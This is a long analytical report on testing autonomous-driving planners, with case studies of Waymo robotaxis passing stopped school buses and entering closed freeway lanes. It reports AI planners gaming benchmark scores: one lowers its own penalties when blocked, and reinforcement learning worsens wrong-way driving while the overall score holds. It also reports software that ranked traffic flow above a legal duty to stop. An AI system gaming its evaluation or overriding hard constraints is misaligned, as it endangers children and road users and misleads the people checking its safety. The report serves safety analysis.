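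The same trade-off arises when a car combines several sensors. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* reports that braking whenever any one of three sensors signals a hazard triples the probability of unnecessary braking. Suppose each sensor independently raises a false alarm in one in 1,000 decisions and misses a real hazard just as often.

| The car brakes when | Needless braking | Missed hazard |
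|---|---|---|
| any sensor asks | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| at least two ask | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| all three ask | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 |

Adding sensors and requiring two to agree improves both figures, which no adjustment of a single sensor's threshold could do.

Simulations with complete planners also show a downside to caution. *SafetyNet* (2021) describes a learned planner with a fallback layer that replaces unsafe paths. The layer reduced collisions by 95 percent and close calls by 40 percent but increased passive driving by 29.5 percent. Uncomfortable braking fell by 92 percent, so the layer did not prevent collisions simply by braking hard. This tradeoff is good for a robotaxi if passive driving means arriving a little late, but worse if it means stopping in moving traffic.

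Some fallbacks also have trouble getting the car moving again. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several designs in simulation, and the one based on RSS could not continue in any test where an object remained in front of the car. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a monitor that occasionally triggered the fallback when the system would not have violated any safety constraint. The framework could not switch back to normal operation, even after a single false alarm.

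Part of this choice belongs to society rather than to engineers. Mobileye gives the example of a street lined with parked cars, where a child on an electric bike could ride out suddenly. The safest car would crawl, but no human drives that slowly, because people accept some risk to keep traffic moving. Mobileye wants regulators to set the acceptable level of risk, as with the braking limits in RSS. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) adds that matching the average human crash rate is not enough, and that a company must also be open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. Mobileye sells driving systems and has an interest in clear limits on its liability, but the argument holds for any developer. Uber drew such a line with its one-second pause, which the public learned about only after someone had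 died.

A car that is unsure can often slow down instead of choosing between a full stop and full speed. Slowing from 15 to 10 m/s cuts its stopping distance from 28 to 12.5 metres when braking at 4 m/s². A car that approaches a school bus this way has more time to check the stop arm. It can stop gently if the arm is out, and it loses only a few seconds if the arm is folded away.

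## Testing the planner in rare traffic situations

### Violations per mile and per encounter

A robotaxi may drive for weeks without meeting a stopped school bus, so ordinary driving reveals little about how it responds to one. Suppose a car meets one every 10,000 miles (16,000 km) and illegally passes one in every hundred. Its developer can truthfully report one violation per million miles, which sounds excellent, but even a car that illegally passed every bus would have only one violation per 10,000 miles. The rate would also drop to zero during the summer holidays, when school buses stop running, even if the car had not improved.

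Dividing by encounters gives 1 percent for the first car and 100 percent for the second, whatever the season. The count has to come from the simulator's records or from people reviewing recordings, not from the car's perception. Otherwise, when the car mistakes a bus for a parked truck, neither the encounter nor the violation is counted.

A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent encounters without a violation is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

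$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 encounters with stopped buses and no violations, the planner's true violation rate could still be about 1 percent. At that rate, a fleet that meets 1,000 stopped buses a week would pass about ten of them each week. Collecting the 300 encounters takes 3 million miles of driving.

| Clean encounters | Miles needed | Highest plausible rate | Violations this allows the fleet |
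|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 million | 1 in 100 | 10 a week |
| 3,000 | 30 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 a week |
| 156,000 | 1.56 billion | 1 in 52,000 | 1 a year |

A single violation in the 300 encounters would raise the highest plausible rate to about 1.6 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the test encounters resemble those the car will meet later. If only 15 of the 300 buses stayed longer than a minute, the record is compatible with a planner that passes 18 percent of such buses. A planner that breaks the rule only when the wait is long could easily go unnoticed. If the developer changes the software after 2 million miles, the old encounters provide little evidence about how the new version behaves. Developers therefore have to stage rare situations instead of waiting for them.

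### interPlan

One way to find difficult situations is to search existing recordings. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) tried this with nuPlan in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, using PDM-Closed, a hand-written planner that follows the centre of its lane. The planner scored below 60 percent in 51 scenes of a standard test set. Twenty of these were simulation failures, such as a car that started off the road. Eight contained simulated drivers who behaved unrealistically, for instance by running a red light, and 13 showed only basic mistakes by the planner. The other ten were collisions, six with pedestrians and four during merges.

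Hallgarten and colleagues therefore built their own benchmark, interPlan, by altering recorded scenes. They added traffic cones, parked vehicles, crashed cars, and pedestrians who step into the road as the planner's car approaches. In other scenes they moved the destination so that the car has to change lanes, sometimes among drivers who make room only once it has fully merged. The benchmark has 80 scenes, ten of each of eight types.

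PDM-Closed scored 92 on ordinary nuPlan scenes and 42 on interPlan. The best learned planners scored 25. Later planners have done better:

| Planner | Type | interPlan score |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 25 |
| ExecDiffuser | Learned | 38 |
| LAD | Learned, with a language model | 40 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 42 |
| AWM-Planner | Learned, trained against simulated attackers | 46 |
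| RAD | Hand-written | 72 |
| RAD-LAD | Combination of RAD and LAD | 74 |

These scores come from *RAD-LAD*, *ExecDiffuser* (2026) and *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026). Comparing scores from different papers requires care because the papers may use different versions of the test. Nie and colleagues report that PDM-Closed gets 41.8 on the version they call InterPlan10, which matches the 2024 result, but 69.6 on the one they call Full. In *TerraTransfer++*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) report 70.9 for a policy trained by self-play and 63.7 for the best earlier imitation planner. The self-play policy's lead over PDM-Closed could be large or almost zero, depending on which version was used.

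RAD extends PDM-Closed with lane changes and new route options at every time step. Its 30-point gain on interPlan suggests that much of the benchmark's difficulty came from a missing manoeuvre rather than from the need to understand unusual scenes.

A high score also does not show that a planner obeys rules when doing so slows it down. In interPlan, a car that gets stuck in front of an obstacle scores zero. In the overtaking and accident scenes, the benchmark switches off its penalty for driving against traffic, since the car has to use the oncoming lane. This is sensible for a broken-down truck. RAD takes advantage of it by reducing its own penalties for driving in the wrong direction and leaving the drivable area when it detects a blockage. On a separate set of interPlan scenes, this raised its score from 90.2 to 93.0. None of the eight scene types has an obstacle that the law requires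 the car to wait behind, such as a stopped school bus.

*nuReasoning* (2026), a newer benchmark of rare situations, would give more credit for such a wait. Once a path passes checks for collisions and road departures, half of its score depends on how closely it matches the human driver's. A planner therefore scores well for waiting for the bus if the driver waited, but also for rolling through a stop sign if the driver did. The benchmark also scores only a single five-second path, with surrounding traffic replaying its recorded movements, so it cannot show whether the car would still be waiting a minute later.

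### Navhard

Navhard, the difficult test set of NAVSIM's second version, tests planners that drive from sensor data. In the first stage, the planner receives a recorded scene and returns a four-second path. In the second, it plans again from synthetic images that show the scene from positions the car might have reached, including some slightly off course. The score is an extended version of PDMS, and the overall result is roughly the product of the two stages' scores.

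Xiong and colleagues give the following results.

| Planner | Input | Trained on human driving | Navhard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF, an older planner | Camera | Yes | 25.1 |
| DrivoR-Scale | Camera | Yes | 54.6 |
| PDM-Closed | True positions | Hand-written | 56.6 |
| DriveZero-Scale | Camera | No | 57.1 |
| TerraTransfer++ | Camera | No | 59.4 |
| Teacher of TerraTransfer++ | True positions | No | 62.1 |

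The teacher learned from the drives of a self-play policy, and the camera planner learned to reproduce the teacher's decisions from images. Learned planners that use only cameras can now beat a hand-written planner that receives the exact position of every road user. But they are still much weaker once they are off course. TerraTransfer++ scores 89.1 in the first stage and 66.5 in the second, where it leaves the drivable area in about one scene in ten.

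The drop is much larger for some rules than for others. For the version of AutoDrive-P3 that Ye and colleagues trained first for progress and then for safety, the collision score falls from 97.1 to 81.6 and the drivable-area score from 86.9 to 72.1. The traffic-light score falls only from 99.3 to 98.0, but it is an average over all scenes, and a scene with no red light counts as a pass. If one scene in 20 had a red light in the car's path, a score of 98 would mean that the car ran 40 percent of those lights. As with violations per mile, the remedy is to divide by the number of encounters.

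An overall score can also hide worse compliance with a particular rule. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, compared planners before and after reinforcement learning. On Navhard's original scenes, the smaller ReCogDrive model made more progress after the training and left the road less often, but its score for driving in the correct direction fell from 98.4 to 95.6. Its overall score hardly changed. They also built 42 pairs of nearly identical paths, with one path in each pair running against traffic for 8.8 metres on average. The original PDMS, which gives direction no weight, differed by about 0.00002 between the two paths.

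### Searching for failures

Hand-built scenes cover only the situations someone has thought of. A search can find others by varying the speeds, positions and timing in a scene, or by training simulated drivers to make driving difficult for the planner.

Nie and colleagues do the second. They start with a traffic model that has learned from recordings how drivers move, and make each simulated driver either ordinary or an attacker. Training rewards the attackers for reducing the planner's progress and safety. To measure an attacker's contribution, the method reruns the scene with that driver in the ordinary role and compares the results. At most two drivers may attack, and the second joins only if a separate classifier predicts this will make the situation harder.

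The attackers lowered the average score of seven planners from 70.2 to 67.5, although they had trained against only one. Progress and time to collision changed most, while compliance with speed limits and driving direction barely changed. The attackers boxed the car in, but they rarely created a situation in which the car could gain by breaking a traffic rule. A search for that kind of failure should instead lengthen the lawful wait, clear the next lane or partly hide the stop arm, and count a success whenever the car breaks the rule.

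Stronger attacks can make a test less useful. In the experiments of Nie and colleagues, the most aggressive search methods disrupted the planner more but produced less realistic traffic. In HUGSIM's hardest tier, according to Xiong and colleagues, some simulated drivers hit the tested car whatever it does. A policy that simply accelerates straight ahead scores 0.227 there, while their planner, which waits for oncoming vehicles, scores 0.162, so a developer who chose between them by this test would select the one that ignores other traffic.

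Learned traffic models are also least reliable in situations their recordings seldom contain, which are the ones under test. If few recordings include a stopped school bus, the simulated drivers around it may behave in ways no real driver would. Nie and colleagues' model builds all movement from a fixed vocabulary, which the planner shares, so the test can never include a movement missing from that vocabulary. They acknowledge that their method depends on the traffic model's accuracy and does not cover every scenario.

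A search that finds no violations does not establish a violation rate. The 3/*n* rule applies only when the tested encounters represent those on the road, and a search selects unusual ones. A search can still find situations for the developer to add to a fixed set of tests.

### A test plan

The test plan starts with a list of every rule the car must obey. For each rule, the developer records when it applies, what counts as a violation and how the test detects one. Writing this down exposes gaps in the testing. *GRID-Planner* (2026), for example, reports results on nuPlan and interPlan but does not evaluate red-light violations separately, because its developers could extract only limited information about the signals. Each rule also needs scenes where it seems to apply but doesn't, such as a parked school bus with its arm folded away, because otherwise a car that never moved would pass.

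The developer then varies how long obeying the rule delays the car. Suppose two planners each meet 12,000 simulated school buses with their stop arms out, 3,000 at each of four waiting times:

| Time the bus stays | Illegal passes, planner A | Illegal passes, planner B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0 | 80 |
| 30 seconds | 0 | 85 |
| 90 seconds | 30 | 78 |
| 5 minutes | 300 | 87 |

Each planner passes 330 buses, or 2.75 percent. Planner A obeys the rule until the wait becomes long, which suggests that its objective causes the violations. Planner B passes about the same number of buses at every waiting time, so it more likely fails to recognise the stop arm. A higher penalty for passing might help Planner A but would probably do little for Planner B.

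These tests contain about 360 hours of waiting, which is feasible in a simulator that represents road users as simple shapes. But Xiong and colleagues estimate that rendering camera images during training would be roughly 6,000 times slower. A practical compromise is to run every test with simple shapes and realistic perception errors, then repeat a sample of the tests with rendered images and with a real bus on a closed track.

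The next tests combine rules that conflict. For example, the car might be waiting behind a school bus when an ambulance approaches from behind. Twenty rules form 190 pairs, few enough for engineers to review each pair and write down the correct behaviour before the test. If they decide afterwards, they may be tempted to accept whatever the planner did.

The developer should repeat all of these tests after each change to prediction or perception, even if the planner stays the same. When the penalty for passing a stopped school bus is finite, lower confidence that the stop arm is out reduces the expected penalty. A perception update that lowers this confidence could therefore make an unchanged planner start passing stopped buses. Waymo's school bus violations also emerged with a new software release.

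Changes to the controller, which turns the planned path into steering and braking, need the same treatment. Zhu and colleagues tested a planner called Qwen-Drive in 288 simulated scenes. With a controller that tracked the plan approximately, reinforcement learning reduced road departures from 66 to 27. When the simulator moved the car exactly as planned, the same training increased them from 26 to 111. In an earlier run with exact tracking, 83 percent of the trained planner's plans showed the car slowing down. But in 196 of 287 scenes, every new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had for the same moment. A test that examined each plan separately would usually have shown the car about to slow down and missed these increases.

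### What should block a release

One confirmed violation of a hard constraint in these tests should block the release if the car could have obeyed the rule and no higher-ranked rule required the violation. A better benchmark score or a low average violation rate should not offset it. The developer has to find the cause, fix it and rerun the whole set of tests, because adding 1,000 clean encounters would not remove the cause.

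Simulated scenes can be faulty, as 20 in nuPlan were, so a strict criterion could block a safe release. Engineers should therefore be able to dismiss a failure, but only if they show that the scene is faulty, for instance because no possible path would have complied. Someone outside the planning team should approve each dismissal.

Too little testing should also block a release. To support a limit of one violation per 1,000 encounters, the developer needs 3,000 encounters without a violation for each rule at each length of delay. If the delays were pooled, the developer could reach that total with thousands of short waits and only a handful of long ones. The developer should also hold the release if the car stops for parked buses much more often than the previous version, since unnecessary stops in traffic carry their own risks.

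In a fleet that meets 1,000 stopped buses a week, a release that passes testing could still break the rule once a week, and the simulator may have missed a worse problem. The developer can limit the damage by first installing the software on a tenth of the fleet. If the true violation rate is 1 percent, a violation will probably occur among those cars within three weeks. With the whole fleet, one would occur within about two days, but if reviewing the recordings then takes a week, the fleet would commit about ten more violations in the meantime, compared with one for the smaller group.

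## Investigating failures: robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a school bus that was letting children off. The bus's red lights were flashing, its stop arm was out, and a second arm blocked the space in front of the bus. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, passing close to the children, and drove the length of its left side, past the stop arm. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, gives this account in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened its investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles (3.2 million km) a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

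### The recall filing

Waymo filed a recall on 10 December. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that it had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could determine that the car might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

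The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. Then a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, it sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was obstructing a priority vehicle.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases the software with the new prediction method |
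| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus, then drives on with the stop arm still out |
| 25 September | Waymo incurs the first of 12 citations that it links to the behaviour |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in illegal passes and identify the behaviour |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule |
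| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 14 November | Waymo incurs the last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |

The first known event happened on the same date as the Atlanta incident and may be the same one, although Waymo names no city and describes a car that slowed rather than stopped. Waymo finished installing the fix eight weeks after that date. The recall required no further work on the cars because Waymo owns them all and had already updated them. Waymo reported no collisions.

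According to Waymo, the updated software no longer prioritizes clearing the way for other vehicles over waiting for a school bus with active signals. The update also included other improvements to driving around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

A wrong priority can stay hidden until another component changes. Suppose the old prediction method wrongly predicted that the car was blocking a bus in one of every 100,000 encounters, and the new method does so in one of every 500. If clearing the way outranks waiting, these errors cause illegal passes 200 times as often, even though the ranking hasn't changed. If waiting comes first, neither method's errors make the car pass the bus. An engineer who reviewed only the prediction method could miss the problem, because the new method might well be better on average, so a developer has to repeat the school bus tests after every release.

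### An aim to keep traffic moving

The filing is the clearest public record of driving software putting traffic flow ahead of a legal duty to stop. Most evidence about robotaxi failures comes from video, which rarely shows whether a car missed a signal or detected it and drove on anyway. Here the manufacturer told its regulator that the aim of keeping traffic moving had competed with the duty to stop, and described a fix that put the duty first. The cars had also begun to yield to the bus, so the software had detected at least some reason to stop.

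The aim was to help other vehicles rather than to get the robotaxi to its destination sooner, and in ordinary traffic, moving out of a bus's way is good driving. But Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a bus loading children will stay where it is until the driver has closed the door and turned off the signals. Until then, the robotaxi has no reason to clear the way for it.

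Waymo does not state which components involved were learned. The new prediction method may have been a retrained network, since prediction is usually learned, but the decision to clear the way could have come from hand-written code, a learned policy or both. Koopman speculates that the violations began with a major change to end-to-end machine learning, and the filing neither supports this nor rules it out. The case therefore shows that a progress objective overrode a hard constraint in cars on public roads, but not that the cars learned to do this from a training reward.

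Waymo also doesn't explain how the new priority works. In a strict ranking, no amount of obstruction could justify passing the bus. If Waymo only gave waiting a larger weight, the car could still pass the bus if it predicted with enough confidence that it was blocking someone.

### Violations that the filing does not explain

In a letter to Waymo on 20 November 2025, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the Austin Independent School District counted 19 illegal passes since the school year began, an average of 1.5 a week. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the behaviour in the recall, so at least seven of the Austin violations are not among them. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Any that occurred before 20 August cannot have resulted from the August release.

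The videos also suggest that the failures may have had more than one cause. Koopman says many of them show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down, whereas Waymo described cars that were stopping or had stopped. Kris Hafezizadeh, the Austin district's transportation director, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all. A car that stopped and then drove on may have been trying to clear the way, but one that never slowed down more likely failed to recognise the bus or its signals.

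Waymo's work after the fix suggests that recognition also needed improvement. In a statement that Koopman reproduces, the company told an Austin television station that it had collected data with the district on various light patterns and conditions. In early December, the district lent Waymo its parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed.

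The district complained that five violations had occurred after 5 November, when Waymo assured it that software updates were in place. In one of them, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. These violations show that Waymo's assurance was premature, but they are weak evidence that the November fix failed, because some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 violations to 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the update.

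An incident on 1 December is stronger evidence, because by then every affected car had the update. According to the district's account in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute while students boarded. The signals had therefore come on early enough for the car to respond.

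By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, five of them in the previous six or so school weeks. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, the expected number was nine. If that rate had not changed, there would still be about a one-in-nine chance of seeing five or fewer, so the early figures are compatible with a modest improvement or none.

### The dispute over suspending service

The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee compliance. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether Waymo would agree to the request, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo decided on the recall eight days later but refused to suspend service. It believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according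 to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

Koopman argues that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars may drive themselves. Waymo could have done this without a complete shutdown by having its cars avoid scheduled bus stops at the scheduled times, or treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading. The second option would sometimes have left a car stuck behind a parked bus, but it would have been a temporary measure to protect children. Koopman thinks Waymo put its operations ahead of safety by carrying on unchanged. Waymo's answer depends on whether its cars did better than the drivers they replaced.

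### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends safety changes, opened its own investigation in January 2026. Its preliminary report covers an incident in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction on the undivided road was the first vehicle to stop.

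Three passenger vehicles then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus in the lane next to the Waymo car before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, and none crashed.

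Waymo had corrected the priority in November, but the correction could not prevent this because the car accepted the agent's answer that the signals were not active. The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered wrongly or whether the passing traffic contributed.

The design still gave one answer a great deal of authority. Suppose that the car's sensors put the chance of active signals at 90 percent, and that an agent gives the wrong answer one time in 50. After a "no", the chance that the signals are active is

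$$\frac{0.9\times0.02}{0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.98}\approx0.16$$

If passing an active bus is 999 times as bad as a needless wait, the car should go only when the chance that the bus is still active is below one in 1,000. A second agent who independently answered "no" would lower that chance only to about one in 270. On these assumptions, the car should keep waiting until its own sensors detect that the arms have folded, and use the agent's answer only as a reason to look again. A lower initial estimate would justify relying more on the agent, but nobody has published what the car's software estimated on 12 January.

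NHTSA had already identified remote assistance as a possible weakness. On 3 December, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo what role remote assistance plays and what criteria the software or an agent uses to decide that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. After the January incident, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also investigated how Waymo and six other companies use remote staff.

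### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

When the NTSB opened its investigation, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). Waymo also cited its low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians, but that rate does not measure how often its cars stop for school buses.

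Human drivers do often break this law. Cameras on Austin's 519 school buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, according to School Transportation News, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the district installed them. The best argument for Waymo's refusal to suspend service is that if robotaxis pass stopped buses less often than the drivers they replace, suspending them could put children at greater risk.

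Koopman disputes the premise. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, or 12 for every 100 cars. He estimates the rate for human drivers in the area at roughly one per 100. The district also reported that about 98 percent of drivers who received a violation notice in the first semester did not receive another, while Waymo's cars kept repeating the offence.

Comparing violations per vehicle is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi drives for much of the day. NHTSA's October figures of two million miles a week and an estimated 2,000 vehicles work out to 1,000 miles (1,600 km) per vehicle per week. If a private car covers about 250 miles a week, the twelvefold difference per vehicle shrinks to about threefold per mile. The difference is larger if the 7,000 human violations cover a full year, since Waymo's 24 occurred over about five months.

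Neither calculation shows whether Waymo's cars do better than human drivers, because neither gives the number of illegal passes per stopped bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each of its vehicles had encountered. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed human rates of illegal passing before it decided on the recall, but the filing contains neither those rates nor Waymo's own. Without them, outsiders cannot check the claim that the cars do better than people. Even a lower rate would not excuse individual violations, because the duty to stop under Texas law applies to every vehicle at every stopped bus.

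### The federal query into the fix

The violations continued into spring. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March 2026 while children were boarding.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query. NHTSA will assess whether the recall remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

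NHTSA has not published how many violations happened after 17 November 2025. It says only that "a majority" of the incidents it identified happened after that date, and it keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) explains. If NHTSA counted all 19 violations that Austin recorded before that date, at least 20 must have happened afterwards. But its public summary lists only eight citations from the Austin district, so its count may not include all 19.

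Most of the incidents occurred after the fix, so correcting the priority did not end the illegal passes. This fits the evidence from January that some of them had other causes. The violation rate may still have fallen. Only about nine weeks passed between the wide deployment of the faulty release and the completion of the fix, whereas schools were open for roughly 35 weeks between the fix and the query. The later period could therefore contain most of the incidents even if the weekly rate had fallen by half.

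Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March". If this is true, it is better evidence of improvement than anything from the first weeks after the fix. Schools were open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and the query. At the original Austin rate, Waymo would have committed about 30 violations in that city alone. No violations in 20 weeks would mean, with 95 percent confidence, a rate below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the original rate. But Waymo is cited only if someone records a violation and pursues it, and buses in other cities may have no cameras. NHTSA can also count incidents that never led to a citation, such as the one Waymo found through its own monitoring in September 2025.

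A recall query can lead NHTSA to seek a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the January incident. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028.

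## Investigating failures: closed lanes, floodwater, police signals and red lights

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes that were under construction. As with the school buses, Waymo told its regulator that the software had prioritized the wrong aim. But this time that aim was avoiding other hazards on the freeway, so the conflict was between two safety aims and was not clearly a case of progress overriding a rule.

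### Thirteen entries into construction zones

The first entries happened in Phoenix a month earlier. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, one car drove past a ramp closure sign into a freeway construction zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. These closures were planned, so a car with an up-to-date map could have avoided them without reading a sign. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn about and respond to closures. It restricted freeway driving again after the seven Bay Area entries, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 cars.

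Waymo gives two causes, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and failing to recognise the construction zone. For Phoenix, it mentions only that the cars did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area, it joins the two causes with "and/or", so some cars may have missed the closure while others detected it and drove in anyway.

Nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, but the cars drove through the work zones at speed. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out" near a merge of several lanes. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, describes a couple whose robotaxi sped through a construction zone that month while police chased it.

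All 13 entries happened on three days. Unlike human drivers, a fleet's cars share their software, so if one car misreads a closure, the next probably will too. The number of entries then depends partly on how quickly the company notices the first one and warns the other cars.

### When two safety aims compete

Waymo does not specify which hazards the cars were avoiding. A car beside a lane closure might move away from a truck that is merging too closely, or avoid braking hard in front of fast traffic. If a crash is otherwise certain and the closed lane is visibly empty, a planner that puts human life first should cross the cones. An absolute rule against entering closed lanes would therefore be wrong, unlike the rule against passing a stopped school bus to save time.

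The two causes are also hard to separate, because low confidence that a lane is closed can have the same effect as a low priority for staying out of it. Suppose a planner assigns 2 points of risk to staying beside the truck and 10 points to entering a closed lane. If it is only 15 percent confident that the lane is closed, entering has an expected risk of 1.5 points, so the car enters. The car would stay out if the 10 points were doubled to 20, which raises the expected risk to 3, or if the confidence rose to 25 percent, which raises it to 2.5. An engineer could not tell from a video of the car which number was wrong.

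Progress may also have played a part. If the hazard was being hit from behind while driving slowly, keeping up speed served both safety and progress. A developer could separate these explanations in simulation by varying the scene around the same coned lane:

- If entries become more common as the queue in the open lane grows, the planner is probably trading the rule for time.
- If they become more common as other vehicles merge more closely, it is probably avoiding those vehicles.
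- If they depend mainly on lighting or the spacing of the cones, the car is probably failing to recognise the closure.

Waymo's June remedy addressed both stated causes. The new software recognises freeway construction zones better and prioritises them more appropriately over other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that it may be in such a zone, which shortens the stopping distance. A car braking at 4 m/s² needs about 106 metres to stop from 65 mph (105 km/h) and about 31 metres from 35 mph (56 km/h). The update also improved the response to emergency vehicles in construction zones, and Waymo separately gave remote assistance more ability to help a car that has entered one.

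Waymo installed the software from 16 to 29 June. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, before every car had the update, though it may have sent only updated cars at first.

### Eleven more entries after the remedy

The remedy failed during the autumn. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo counted eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the new recall report, 26E086, which Wilkins quotes. Three days later, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes.

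The phrase "reduce exposure" suggests that the November update mainly steered cars away from closures Waymo already knew about. That would make entries rarer but would not help a car that comes across an unexpected row of cones. The three later entries are consistent with this weakness but do not prove it.

It is also unclear why the first of these incidents came more than three months after the return to freeways. The June remedy may have worked until a later release or an increase in freeway driving exposed another weakness. Or Waymo may have started counting only on 1 October. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall covered the fifth and sixth.

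The published accounts of the November recall do not mention the aim of avoiding other hazards. Wilkins quotes the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which mainly suggests a recognition error. But a car can recognise a closure and still fail to avoid it, so this wording does not rule out another priority error.

### A police traffic break

According to Rivers, the day after the three cars entered the closed lanes, another Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back freeway traffic in a manoeuvre known as a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more California Highway Patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap ahead where crews can remove debris or clear a crash. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked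 its way there as well.

This looks more like progress overriding a constraint than anything in the construction recall, but the video does not show why the car did it. The planner may have recognised the traffic break and passed anyway, putting progress above a police instruction. It may instead have recognised only a slow vehicle weaving across the road and tried to pass it, since overtaking slow traffic is normally allowed. That would still not explain why the car used the shoulder, which ordinary overtaking does not justify.

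In the second case, the planner fails to recognize a reason to wait, so it follows its progress objective, which rewards moving. Missed restrictions therefore tend to produce illegal driving rather than unnecessary stops. A developer can weaken this tendency by making the planner slow down behind any police car with flashing lights until it has established what the police want.

### California's freeway ban

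The California DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permits on 11 November and announced it six days later. The restriction covers both the deployment permit and the permit for driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. The DMV cited three cars that had entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and the traffic break on Highway 280.

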